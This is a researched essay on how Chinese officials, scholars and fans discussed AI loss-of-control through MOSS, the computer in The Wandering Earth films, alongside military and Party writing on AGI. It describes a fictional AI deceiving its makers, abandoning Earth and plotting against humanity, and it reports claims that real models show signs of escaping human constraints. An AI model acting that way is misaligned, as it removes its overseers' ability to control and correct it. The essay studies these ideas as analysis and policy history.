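All these people were science fiction writers, though, and editors may have treated their essays and talks as harmless extensions of their stories. A warning from a government scientist or a newspaper's technology desk would be stronger evidence that people could give such warnings freely. Zhou Hongyi, a technology businessman, did warn about software, but he did so in 2026, so his warning doesn't show how freely someone outside the genre could have spoken ten years earlier.

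### What fiction could still add

Someone who favours the shelter reading could accept all this and reply that fiction reached far more people than a book of essays. Fiction could also show a government failing to control a machine, which an essay about China could not easily do.

The first half of that reply is right. Science and Technology Daily (2025) reports that science fiction films took 6.7 billion yuan in Chinese cinemas in 2024, down 41.9 percent from the year before. That implies about 11.5 billion in 2023, so the prequel, with just over 4 billion, would account for about a third of that year's total. Even at 50 yuan each, it sold about 80 million tickets. Very few of the 758 new science fiction books published in 2024 can have had an audience even one percent as large.

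A larger audience isn't evidence that people needed fiction to get past censorship, because blockbusters also reach more people than essays in countries without film censors. If anything, the size of the audience gave officials more reason to worry about MOSS, yet they approved both films in which it appears.

The world government in the first film has kept the ark's true purpose secret. A newspaper article arguing that China's leaders might deceive the public in this way, or hand power to a machine they couldn't switch off, would have been much riskier than one about AI in general, but a film could at least raise the possibility.

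It did so at some distance from China, however. The failing government belongs to the whole world, and the Chinese characters are wise or heroic. Fiction about problems in China had no special freedom. The Health Department stopped Ye's AIDS story over a much smaller failing. ChinaFile notes that *Snowpiercer*, a South Korean-led production about a revolt by the poor on a train carrying the last survivors of humanity, opened in China in 2014. Filmmakers therefore had some room to tell grim stories about bad or failing rulers if the rulers weren't Chinese, whether or not the story involved AI.

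### Refusals that nobody sees

Refusals that were never made public could still change this picture. Chan Koonchung, whose novel is banned, has observed that the authorities are more likely to ignore a controversial author than to condemn one in public. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, not publishing a work is usually enough in a small genre. Han Song has a prominent job as a state journalist, yet much of his fiction cannot be published on the mainland. He often writes about technology that controls people, so it would help to know why each piece was turned down, but editors and officials rarely explain such decisions publicly.

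Film censorship is no easier to check. "Technical reasons" can cover anything, and outsiders learned that *One Second* and *The Eight Hundred* had been withdrawn only because festivals had already announced them. Zhang wrote that producers had filed about 280 science fiction projects for cinemas and streaming sites in 2019. Some may well have had a plot about a computer turning on its makers that was later cut without outsiders noticing.

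## How officials and institutions took up the theme

At least one Chinese commentator has used MOSS to warn about real military software. The piece circulates in English as *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*, and its subtitle calls for early warning of rebellion in intelligent command and control systems, which help commanders direct their forces. The military term "defection" suggests a concern with whether MOSS deserted its post and whether anybody could have seen it coming, rather than whether it is evil. In the first film, MOSS does give a warning sign when it puts the crew into hibernation before taking the station away.

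A single commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. Most official bodies seem to have praised *The Wandering Earth* without mentioning its computer, and later warned about losing control of AI without mentioning the film.

### The film authority's symposium

On 20 February 2019, about two weeks after the film opened, the national film authority held a symposium on it in Beijing. By then the film had sold more than 85 million tickets. Guangming Daily (2019) printed extracts from six speakers in an article whose title translates as *Hard Technology and Soft Culture Build a Chinese Science Fiction Blockbuster*. They were three professors, a film director, a press official from the space agency, and the novelist Han Song, who spoke both as a writer and as an editor at the state news agency Xinhua.

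Wang Yichuan of Peking University compared the plan to move the Earth with Chinese legends about defending one's home, such as the one about a foolish old man who sets out to dig away a mountain. Hu Zhifeng of Beijing Normal University called the plan a "China solution", in which humanity forms a joint government and takes the planet with it. Yin Hong of Tsinghua University admired the father's death because he dies for both his son and humanity.

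None of the six mentions MOSS or AI in the extracts, although the plot gave them several chances to. The father in Yin's example dies destroying the station that MOSS is trying to save. The joint government that Hu praised had secretly approved the station as an ark. Wang liked the film for breaking with American stories in which people escape from a doomed Earth, and in this film MOSS is the one who tries to escape. Wang didn't draw the conclusion, but by this reasoning MOSS would stand for the American formula, and its defeat would prove the Chinese alternative right. This reading suggests how a patriotic viewer could enjoy the film without finding anything awkward in MOSS.

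Meng Hua, the space agency official, thought the film had too little technology in it, handled science less well than emotion, and had too few links to real research. Meng proposed a permanent arrangement for the film and space authorities to plan films together. Future films could also cover the other defence industries, which Meng listed as nuclear, aviation, shipbuilding, weapons and electronics. The space agency had already applied in 2018 for approval of a joint production with Macau.

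Han Song's silence about runaway AI is the most surprising, because nearly twenty years earlier he had written a novel in which China hands its affairs to an AI and can no longer cope without it. At the symposium he called the film a tribute to the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic and credited government support for the genre's success. He also said that science fiction is valuable because it alerts people to danger, and that it had predicted crises. He gave no examples, though a runaway machine would have been an obvious one.

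The newspaper chose the extracts, so somebody may have discussed MOSS and been cut, which would suggest much the same official priorities. The published praise is the kind that the sponsorship reading predicts. China Film later paid for a sequel with a much larger part for MOSS, which makes it less likely that the speakers avoided the theme because it was too delicate for a state event.

### The villain's name on a chatbot

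Newspapers paid more attention to the technology when the prequel came out in January 2023. 海峡都市报, a city newspaper in Fujian, asked scientists whether the film's inventions could become real in *《流浪地球2》中的“硬科技”* (2023). The article's introduction lists the space elevator, the mechanical exoskeletons and an all-seeing quantum computer among the things that thrilled audiences. In the film, that computer claims to have caused humanity's worst disasters.

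The paper's passage on AI is about Benben, the film's lovable robot dog. Chen Xiaoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, said that AI was already part of ordinary life and that some robots could learn, perceive and even make decisions. He thought people still needed to discuss whether future AI should work the way human intelligence does, and how that would affect humanity. The paper then used the film, a story about rogue AI, to promote the government's plan for the robot industry, which aimed for revenue to grow by more than 20 percent a year until 2025.

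In the same year, Fudan University in Shanghai had a chatbot called MOSS. The instructions for one version of the underlying model, which the website AlphaNeural has reposted, include a sample prompt in Chinese, "The director of The Wandering Earth is". The model correctly completes the sentence with Gwo's name, then adds enthusiastic text that mixes up the casts of the two films and puts the box office at more than 5 billion yuan, which neither film reached.

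Given that prompt, the developers surely had the film in mind when they picked the name, or at least enjoyed the coincidence. The name may have been a joke, and nothing about it suggests that anyone at Fudan was thinking about loss of control. But a leading state university would probably have avoided the name if officials had regarded MOSS as politically sensitive, so the chatbot is modest evidence that they were indifferent to the theme.

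### Plain warnings

At least one plain warning from outside science fiction may be older than the first film. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Ding translated it into English in *The Bostrom of China?*, whose title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book made the subject famous in the West.

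Zhao's essay seems to date from 2018, the year before *The Wandering Earth* came out. If so, a scholar employed by the state could discuss AI that surpasses humanity without turning it into a story. But a philosopher's essay has few readers, and the authorities may tolerate things in one that they would not allow on television.

Official bodies later addressed the danger too. China's AI safety governance frameworks of 2024 and 2025 mentioned loss of control. In January 2025 the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, devoted a full-page article to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, asked whether people could supervise such a system at all. Both were at the National Defense University, the military's highest academy. Hu Xiaofeng had held the rank of major general and was the chief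 designer of the military's first large computer wargaming system.

In their most interesting argument, which is about deterrence, Rong and Hu ask whether commanders can let AGI decide when to fire. If commanders keep that authority, the threat loses much of its force, presumably because people are slower and may hesitate. If they hand it over, machines with no connection to human beings decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu mention research at Cornell University in which language models playing a wargame launched sudden nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, who has said he knows of no case in which a lesser intelligence controlled a greater one.

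The same dilemma appears in the production notes of *The Wandering Earth*, where Gilmar, who proposed the ark, wanted an AI to control it for much the same reason. But Rong and Hu reached it by thinking about nuclear deterrence, and they don't mention any film. They also borrow a remark from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that departs from the usual film plot. He argues that computers don't need to send out killer robots because they can persuade people to pull the trigger.

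Rong and Hu insist that control is necessary but leave open whether it is possible. The article had little visible effect. According to the English translator's closing comments, Chinese military writing over the next year or so turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A scholar at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, chose a different image of disaster. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher there, warned of an AI "Chernobyl accident". He argued that existing work on AI safety looks at how a system runs and what harm it does, but neglects the people responsible for it and the effects on later generations. He wanted regulators to require transparency, set safety thresholds, plan for the worst case and build in redundancy, so that a spare part takes over when something fails. (MOSS is an awkward example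 for advocates of redundancy, since the ark was humanity's spare part.)

Chernobyl was arguably a politically riskier comparison than MOSS, the computer in a patriotic film, would have been. The Soviet Union was run by a communist party, and its officials at first hid the accident. A researcher at the Party School who was willing to use Chernobyl to discuss AI probably didn't leave out MOSS from caution. He may have thought that a real accident made a better argument than an imaginary one.

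In January 2026 the People's Daily printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The headline was a question about why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026). This was nine months before the Party's newspaper interviewed Liu Cixin.

That July, in a survey of AI governance, Xinhua reported Hinton's view that humans must make sure AI does not turn on them. The reporter, Zhang Xiaoru, also cited recent systems that had caused alarm, including a model from the American company Anthropic that had found large numbers of unknown security flaws in common software and worked out how to exploit them. By then, journalists had less need for fictional systems to explain the danger because they could write about real ones.

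### An American film

One official, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, did cite a film when warning about military AI. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked the ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. Jiang said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies would weaken ethical restraints and accountability in war. He added that it could also lead to "technological runaway", and that the disaster in "the American film The Terminator" might come true. The Ministry of National Defense (2026) published his answer in Chinese and English.

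Jiang was speaking for the armed forces and used *The Terminator* to explain a danger he presented as real. Foreign journalists would understand the reference at once, and the story of an American military computer that turns on humanity suited his criticism of the American military. Tens of millions of Chinese people had seen MOSS, but it would have suited that criticism poorly because it works for a world government.

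So Jiang wasn't disowning MOSS, but his answer does show that officials find the theme particularly useful when the dangerous machine is foreign. The ministry's English version still applied the principle to everyone, adding that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version lacks that clause, and in it Jiang says only that humans must remain in charge of military AI.

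### The *Qiushi* essay

The most authoritative warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In an essay whose title translates as *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that don't match what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

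Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs (2026) reports his view in *Trump on superintelligence* but adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan also does not ask anyone to slow down.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It comes at the end of a passage on dangers that cross borders, which first covers faked recordings of politicians, criminals' use of AI to attack water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the rest is about international politics. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and that some governments use security as an excuse for export controls. The essay ends by comparing AI to a very fast horse that humanity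 must learn to ride.

Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter piece that repeated the sentence about human survival word for word. The piece included the essay's account of the challenges but not its proposed solutions.

It has obvious similarities to the films. In both, MOSS escapes human constraints and threatens human survival, by abandoning the Earth in the first film and by plotting against everyone on it in the second.

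The films show much less of how this happens. An intelligence explosion usually means that each version of an AI improves the next, and AI soon surpasses people. The 550 computers build engines without human help, but they don't design their own successors, and MOSS learns from Yaya's digital copy.

MOSS does not acquire a new goal either; it keeps following its order to preserve civilisation. Qing Yuan worries about AI that develops unexpected goals, while the films are about AI that pursues the goals people gave it. Researchers worry about both problems, which need different precautions. For example, checking that MOSS still had its original goal would have revealed nothing wrong.

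Qing Yuan also writes about human survival as though everyone would agree on what it means. MOSS would insist that it was protecting human survival with its embryos and perhaps its digital people. This disagreement over what counts as survival is the best idea in the films, but it is missing from the essay.

As a remedy, Qing Yuan wants countries to cooperate through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. In the production notes for *The Wandering Earth*, however, the United Nations secretly approves the plan that puts MOSS in charge of the ark, so a writer who had learned about AI governance from the film might have trusted international bodies less.

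### Where the wording came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and AI researchers have argued about the idea ever since. The phrase may not have that meaning in *Qiushi*, because, as jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. But together with the remark about unexpected goals, it sounds much more like AI safety research than like either film.

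Chinese readers have had easy access to that research. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a sombre essay on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026. The next day AI Era, an influential account on the messaging service WeChat, published a faithful summary for mainland readers and compared the technology to a sword of Damocles. Nobody has shown that Qing Yuan read that summary or anything like it, but an official who wanted to write about AI escaping human control could find the argument in Chinese, in language close to that of the *Qiushi* essay.

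Fiction may have influenced the official texts without leaving a trace in their wording. An editor who had watched MOSS abandon the Earth might find Hinton's warnings easier to believe, but would have no reason to mention the film in a theory journal. This is plausible, but the texts can't confirm it. The only people they cite are scientists, historians and Xi Jinping, and the only film they mention is American.

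The official texts are also not evidence of what was allowed before they were written. The Party changed its mind about science fiction as a whole between 1983 and 2020, and it could have changed its mind about rogue AI too. An editor in 2000 who was unsure about publishing a story about a murderous computer had no essay in *Qiushi* to cite. The plain warnings by Hao Jingfang and Zhao date only from about 2017. Before that, very few people in any country wrote seriously about AI escaping human control, so the shortage of Chinese warnings from those years is not evidence of suppression.

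## What viewers and fans said online

In February 2019, people on Chinese websites argued mostly about whether *The Wandering Earth* was any good, and whether a patriot could dislike it. They also discussed its physics and plot gaps at length, and MOSS, the film's computer, came up in discussions of the plot gaps. Posts that connect the film with real AI are harder to find, and the clearest examples were written after ChatGPT's release.

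Daxue Consulting's *The Wandering Earth movie* reports about 1.55 billion reads and 1.274 million discussions for the film's main hashtag on Weibo, a service similar to X. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the film had 45,853 followers and 4,140 questions. But the loudest argument was on Douban, where people rate films, books and music.

### The rating fight

*The Wandering Earth* started on Douban with a rating of 8.5 out of 10. A week after the release it had fallen to 7.9, and users suspected foul play. Laurie Chen reported in *Chinese sci-fi blockbuster The Wandering Earth attacked by trolls in one-star wars* that some users posted screenshots of messages offering them 1,000 yuan (about $147) to write a bad review or cut an old rating to one star.

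Douban denied that anyone had paid off its popular reviewers. According to The Paper's *《流浪地球》突遭大量差评?豆瓣回应来了* (2019), its engineers checked the 500 most-liked reviews and found that only four users had changed their rating by more than one star, two lowering it and two raising it. Douban also said it left drastic changes out of the score. This is decent evidence against the rumour about popular reviews, but it doesn't cover people who gave one star from the start.

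There weren't enough of those people to explain the fall, either. One-star ratings made up 2.2 percent of the total at that point. Douban's score is roughly the average number of stars multiplied by two, so a one-star rating is worth 2 points and a five-star rating 10. If every one-star rating had replaced a five-star one, the score would have dropped by

0.022 × (10 − 2) ≈ 0.18 points.

The film's rating had dropped by 0.6. Most of the drop must have come from people who thought the film was all right, as usually happens once the keenest fans have voted.

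One-star voters often had political motives. Some admitted they hadn't seen the film, and one wrote "I just dislike Wu Jing", according to Radii's *“The Wandering Earth”: Propaganda, Ratings Wars, and the Future of Chinese Sci-Fi*. Wu plays the astronaut who destroys MOSS, and was famous for directing and starring in the *Wolf Warrior* films, in which a Chinese soldier beats foreign villains. Afra Wang (2019) wrote on the Financial Times's Chinese site that week that science fiction fans giving five stars were fighting critics who gave one star out of disgust at "Wolf Warrior"-style nationalism.

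The government had made it easier to see *The Wandering Earth* as political. When reporters asked Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, why Zhang Yimou's *One Second* had dropped out of the Berlin festival, she referred them to another department and recommended *The Wandering Earth*.

The film's defenders responded to the one-star ratings with many five-star ones. Some film lovers then gave the film one star to protect Douban's reputation as a place for film criticism. Finally, both camps blamed Douban and gave its app one star in the app stores.

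Radii ended its account of the fight with a line that MOSS delivers in the film: "Never raise your hopes when asking humans to be rational." Radii used it as a joke about people behaving badly online, which depends on readers agreeing with a computer that has just tried to abandon the human race. The line can also be read as a compliment, since the irrational people in the film turn out to be right, but neither reading has much to do with fear of AI.

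### What the critics left out

A hostile critic could have cited MOSS and the world government's secret ark as reasons to distrust governments.

Yuyan, a left-wing writer, attacked the film in an essay on the site Tootopia on 13 February 2019. Chuang, a left-wing journal about China, later translated it. The essay blames two groups for the quarrel. Young online nationalists, known as "Little Pinks", adored Wu Jing. Members of the "Industrial Party", who were older, better educated and believed technology drives all human progress, looked up to Liu Cixin. Yuyan portrays the two groups shouting together, "If you don't give it a good review, you are not Chinese!"

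Yuyan mentions MOSS once, in a list of things that make no sense in the story, complaining that the film makes the computer stupid so that the hero can beat it. Yuyan also accuses the filmmakers of removing the core of science fiction, the relationship between science and human society. That is a strange accusation, since a machine in the film decides who deserves to survive. It suggests that even a reader looking for social criticism didn't take MOSS very seriously.

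Caution is unlikely to be why Yuyan wrote so little about the computer. Yuyan called the film's supporters volunteer propagandists for the state and compared their behaviour to fascism, which was surely riskier than writing a paragraph about a computer. This counts against the shelter reading, because Yuyan discussed sensitive subjects openly and hardly used the fictional danger.

Other viewers connected the film with real life, but not with AI. Its tunnels and trucks reminded Wang of the coal mines of northern China, and the astronaut's angry son of the children whom migrant workers leave with grandparents. Wang reported that some viewers noticed rescue teams reach an engine in Indonesia in the same order that foreign aid arrived after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake.

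Daxue Consulting quotes admirers who liked the film's collective heroism and preferred it to Hollywood's lone saviours. One Zhihu user was paying for friends' tickets to show investors that Chinese science fiction could make money. None of the quoted posts is about AI, but Daxue advises companies on Chinese consumers and had no particular reason to choose posts on that subject.

### Trucks and fire stones

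The first machine from the film to become a meme was a truck rather than MOSS. The huge vehicles that the rescuers drive repeat a safety message in a flat robotic voice, roughly "Routes are countless. Safety is foremost", followed by a warning that relatives will weep. Radii reported that within days two navigation apps were using the recording, and motorway signs around Chongqing, Suzhou and Shanghai displayed the words to people driving home for the holiday.

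Other fans checked the science and debated nuclear fusion and the Roche limit, the distance within which a planet's gravity pulls a smaller body apart.

A Douban user's note on the film's "fire stones" is typical of these discussions. The engines in the film burn rock, and the rescuers haul special stones a long way to restart them. Critics online had called this a blunder because fusion destroys any chemical structure, so an ordinary rock with the same elements should work just as well. The user, a fan of Liu, added another problem. By the user's figures, the easiest kind of fusion needs about 30 million degrees, while fusing the oxygen in rock would need at least 1.5 billion.

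The author reasons that the stone must work like a match. A hydrogen bomb contains a small atomic bomb to set it off, and perhaps the stone does the same for the rock. The rest of the note speculates about how the stone works and why it needs constant power.

Fans of this sort find a plot hole, assume the filmmakers had a reason for it, and work out what that reason could be. They approach MOSS in much the same way.

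### Deserter or loyal servant

Viewers who blame MOSS cite what it does on screen, while those who think it was obeying orders cite the production notes, in which the ark has official approval.

Earlier entries in the notes' timeline, which Moegirlpedia reproduces, complicate the argument. In 2029 hackers publish an American plan to escape in spaceships. Only people with at least $30 million could enter the draw for tickets. Riots follow, and the Americans give up the plan. This may explain why the later ark was secret and carried embryos instead of passengers.

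In 2031 Gilmar, whose team later builds MOSS and proposes the ark, publishes a paper arguing that moving the Earth is impossible. So when MOSS announces in 2075 that the project has failed, it agrees with what its creator had been saying for 44 years.

A fan could argue that MOSS was loyal to Gilmar all along. The notes don't show that he built his opinion into it, but the theory would explain how MOSS could give up on the Earth so fast. It would also make the government's position worse, since the government handed its backup plan to a machine designed by the main opponent of its first plan.

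People who work on AI safety would recognise the dispute, because you can't say whether an AI is obedient until you decide whose orders count. But fans can treat the whole argument as detective work, using the timeline as evidence, without ever thinking about real computers.

### The computer behind everything

In a mid-credits scene in the 2023 prequel, the computer admits that it caused the crises. This settled part of the argument, but left fans to debate how and why it did so.

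The Peliplat reviewer who compares humanity to the astronaut's sick wife noticed on a second viewing that the film's first and last shots are the same close-up of the red dot in a surveillance camera. The reviewer concludes from this that the film has one real storyline, in which MOSS watches human history, and that everything else is what MOSS sees.

The reviewer guesses that, by MOSS's calculation, turning people into software is far more likely to save humanity than the engines are. On this theory, MOSS must stop the engines, even if that means killing everyone. The theory fits MOSS's confession better than the Marxist idea that MOSS creates disasters to unite people.

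The reviewer then argues, as an AI researcher might, that people and MOSS want the same thing but disagree about what "optimal" means, so the film is about who gets to define it. The reviewer considers neither side superior, even though MOSS wants to kill everybody. The review doesn't mention any real AI system. It has no date or named author, and Peliplat isn't one of the big Chinese platforms, so it shows one way a viewer could read the film but little about how most people in China read it.

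The old argument about nationalism also continued. *解构《流浪地球2》的意识形态密码* (2023), a commentary on the overseas Chinese site Wenxuecity, calls MOSS and the digital people the hidden thread of the prequel. But it focuses more on the competing American, Russian and Chinese plans to save humanity, and on how China's victory matches Xi Jinping's talk of a "community of common destiny". The commentary is a useful comparison because censors in Beijing don't control the site, so the writer had nothing to fear from them and still focused more on China's ambitions than on MOSS.

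Fans are now guessing about the third film. On 2 December 2026 a headline on the portal NetEase asked whether rebels had overthrown the world government in the film and promised to identify the characters played by two famous newcomers to the cast.

### From MOSS to real AI

The most obvious link between the film and a real system is Fudan University's chatbot MOSS, which opened for public testing on 20 February 2023, about a month after the prequel's release. 中国日报 announced in the headline of a bilingual article, *《流浪地球2》里的MOSS,被复旦大学做出来了* (2023), that Fudan had built the MOSS from the film. It described the film's computer as self-aware and able to improve itself. The newspaper wrote in English that the chatbot was named after this computer, but in Chinese it noted only that the names were the same.

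People rushed to try MOSS, a chatbot from a Fudan University team, and posted about it. The news quickly reached Weibo's list of top searches, according to 复旦大学's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), an article in the university's own newspaper. The team also received offers of investment, and its leader, Qiu Xipeng, was surprised by the attention.

Qiu called the model a "clever child". In an early test it had answered a Chinese question correctly in English, although Chinese made up less than 0.1 percent of its training data and nobody had trained it to translate. He was too excited to sleep that night. He also let his six-year-old daughter try it, and she happily talked to it for a long time.

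A month after millions of people had watched MOSS plan the end of humanity, people across the country were curious about a program with the same name, and a child was using it as a companion. Some of the people who tested it must have joked about the film, and a few may have been uneasy. Neither newspaper mentions any alarm, but both were celebrating a Chinese answer to ChatGPT and were unlikely to look for it. The enthusiasm matches a finding about Weibo users. *大模型的角色期望* (Ren, Zhang and Yan, 2024) compared Weibo with X and found that the Weibo posts leaned towards practical uses of such models in industry.

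More recent posts readily mention AI, but as a rival to actors or a sign of progress. On 12 November 2026 the film account 电影首映室 posted a scene from the prequel on Weibo in which Andy Lau plays Tu Hengyu, the engineer who uploads his dead daughter. "I feel AI hasn't reached the level of a top actor yet," the account wrote, adding that the performance would move even someone who didn't know the story. The account didn't mention that Lau's character eventually becomes software himself.

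That August, a joke about Gwo's trouble keeping ahead of real technology became a hashtag. On 1 August Huanqiu, the Global Times's website, quoted him as saying that if he didn't hurry, the third film would be a documentary. He was talking about how fast Chinese technology in general was moving, though the remark could sound dark given that the film is about a murderous computer. A news site spread the joke, so it's weak evidence of what fans were thinking.

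### Nobody has counted

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the Chinese discussion of either film was about AI. Researchers have mostly studied foreign reviews. Liu and Deng (2022), in *Network Discourse Analysis Based on Python Emotional and Sentiment Analysis*, used software to score the feelings in overseas reviews of the first film and examined the reviewers' metaphors. He (2026), in *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Overseas Reviews of The Wandering Earth*, collected reviews from IMDb to find out why the film had done well abroad.

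*Fan translation and film criticism in China* (Guo, 2023) does cover Chinese fans, but it is about how they used translation in their online reviews of the film. These scholars wanted to know how the world saw a Chinese film, which has much more to do with the fight on Douban than with MOSS.

Danmaku, the scrolling video comments, would be the best place to look. Each one is tied to a moment in the film, so a researcher could collect everything viewers typed on a site such as Bilibili while MOSS was speaking, and have people sort the comments into jokes, remarks about the plot and thoughts about real AI. The dates would matter too, because ChatGPT came out between the two films, and someone who watched the first one in 2023 might type things that no one would have thought of in 2019.

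### What moderators removed

During the fight over ratings, Douban removed thousands of comments and banned nearly 50 users for breaking its rules, Chen reported in February 2019. The violations involved abusive or fake reviews, and Chen's article does not connect the removals with AI.

Douban's other known removals include works on politically sensitive subjects. The South China Morning Post found no trace there of *Summer Palace*, a film about the Tiananmen crackdown, or of *A Taxi Driver*, a Korean film about soldiers who shoot civilians during protests. A search for *South Park* returned only a legal notice after the cartoon made fun of Chinese censorship. China Digital Times, which archives deleted Chinese material, has preserved an article on 30 films that disappeared from Douban. In June 2021 Douban announced it would delete 46,428 posts and shut down or silence 674 accounts in a campaign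 against unruly fan clubs, according to Global Times' *Douban to delete tens of thousands of posts*.

The record of censored posts includes protest, Tiananmen, mockery of censors and fan warfare, but not stories about dangerous machines. This is consistent with censors being indifferent to such stories, but it is far from proof, because a deleted post usually leaves no trace unless somebody saved a copy. A saved post about MOSS that moderators had removed for its views on AI would be stronger evidence on this question than any number of posts that survived.

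The surviving posts are a poor sample of the audience in other ways. A week after the first film opened, about 772,000 Douban users had marked it as seen, a small share of its cinema audience. The main Weibo hashtag had about 1,200 reads for every post or comment, so nearly everyone was only reading. According to Daxue Consulting, 65 percent of the people who searched for the film on Baidu were male, and more than half were in their thirties.

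Sites also push the most popular posts to the top, which favours jokes and quarrels over quiet worry about computers. ChinaTalk's *Douban, China's Hub for Cultural Discussion, Is Dying* describes users who feel less free to give an honest score because strangers may scold them for it. Families who talked about MOSS on the way home from the cinema, or in a private WeChat chat, left no posts for anyone to search.

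## Whether fiction shaped public views of AI risk

Fans' posts show what they enjoyed about MOSS, but not whether the films changed what anyone believes about real AI. Xu Yingjin (2022), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* that science fiction films do change such beliefs, mostly for the worse, by misrepresenting AI and causing both needless hope and needless panic. Surveys since then have found plenty of hope and little panic about AI in China, but it is hard to trace either to films.

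### Xu's complaint

Xu first argues that screenwriters can have a scientist explain how to repair dinosaur DNA, as in *Jurassic Park*, but that no audience would sit through five minutes on the algorithms behind AI. Filmmakers therefore turn the machine into a character. Viewers readily see a mind in anything that looks slightly human, so they don't ask how it works.

According to Xu, such films teach people that AI usually has a human body, talks and sympathises with people easily, and understands the overall situation better than any person can. MOSS has no body and little sympathy, but it does claim to understand the overall situation.

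Xu's main example of that claim is VIKI, the central computer in the American film *I, Robot*, which calculates that some people must die so that humanity can do better. Xu objects that a computer can calculate quickly without knowing much. VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people and finds too little for everyone, but people also produce resources, and ageing populations may shrink. People also haven't agreed on how to weigh one nation's interests against another's, so they cannot give a computer the right answer.

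This is a good criticism of VIKI's reasoning, and much of it applies to MOSS. It isn't very reassuring, though, because a powerful system can be dangerous even when its reasoning is wrong, and one that kills people because of a crude calculation is worse than one that calculates well.

Xu gives three examples of these mistakes spreading beyond film. Reporters made a celebrity of Sophia, a humanoid robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, although it was little more than a chatbot. Millions were impressed when the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, but few learned that it could do nothing else. Xu also thinks that campaigners against "killer robots" imagine the drones in the film *Oblivion* and forget that human commanders would still choose where such weapons fly and what they may attack.

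None of this shows that films caused the mistakes. Xu has no data on audiences and doesn't quote any campaigner who had *Oblivion* in mind. People could easily have been impressed by AlphaGo without having seen a film about AI. He also doesn't mention any Chinese films, although *The Wandering Earth* had come out three years earlier.

Some of his technical points soon became outdated. He wrote that existing technology could hardly produce a program that chats as freely as the one in the film *Her*, but ChatGPT came out three months later. He also found it hard to imagine why any organisation would develop an automatic weapon entirely outside human control. The military scholars Rong and Hu have since suggested deterrence as a reason.

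### Imagining a risk early

The usual reply to Xu is that fiction can help people imagine a real risk before it arrives. Xu himself provides some evidence for this, noting that stories about artificial minds are older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1956, and that many scientists first became interested in the subject through popular culture.

Zeng Yi, the AI researcher who later discussed superintelligence in the People's Daily, told the Global Times in March 2023 that Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* had inspired his career. Xu uses the same film, about a robot boy who longs for a mother's love, as an example of how cinema misleads people.

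Zeng had also just seen the Wandering Earth prequel. He thought MOSS showed what an AI might do if it had no emotions and didn't understand humans. But he was just as struck by the digital father and daughter who help save the Earth, and said the film had strengthened his wish to build AI with emotions.

The prequel's makers tried harder than most to get the science right. Seventeen scientists advised them, and found that the original plan for destroying the Moon needed a billion times more energy than the script allowed. About a third of the script changed as a result. MOSS's hardware included real cooling equipment from the Chinese company Sugon. The Global Times article describes no similar correction to how MOSS thinks. Xu would expect this, because an algorithm, unlike an explosion, isn't visible to an audience.

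People who take AI risk seriously also complain about films. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, an American group campaigning on these risks, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work "had a Terminator in it". A film can make one version of a danger easy to imagine and others harder. Someone who has watched MOSS may be ready for a computer that seizes control, but not for the slow handover of decisions that Liu Cixin described in 2026.

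### What people wrote about AI

Studies of Chinese social media show how often people brought up such dangers. For *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) collected everything they could find under "AI ethics" and "AI morality" on WeChat and Zhihu up to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, news reports and very short posts, they had 395 WeChat articles, nearly half by researchers, and 372 Zhihu posts, about two-thirds by ordinary users. They then sorted the hopes and concerns in each by hand.

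"Concerns for humanity" made up 10.3 percent of the concerns on WeChat and 9.1 percent on Zhihu. This category covers AI surpassing and threatening people, but also loneliness and the loss of a human touch in medicine, so fear of losing control must account for only part of it. Another category, human autonomy, includes some similar fears, such as Zhihu users' worries about a self-aware AI that manipulates people.

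The Zhihu figure may be a mistake. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call unemployment the second most common concern there, at 11.7 percent, but give no higher figure for any other concern. They also write that Zhihu users emphasized humanity's future more. Humanity's future was probably the most common concern, with a share well above 9.1 percent.

Zhihu users cited *The Matrix*, *Upgrade* and the series *Black Mirror*, mostly when writing about AI as a threat to humanity. WeChat authors cited Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which come from short stories, more often than any other ethical principles. Mao and Shi-Kupfer were cataloguing foreign references, so the absence of MOSS from their examples is little evidence that users didn't mention it. But worries inspired by science fiction were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018, and MOSS first appeared in 2019, so if fiction gave those users the idea, it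 was probably foreign fiction.

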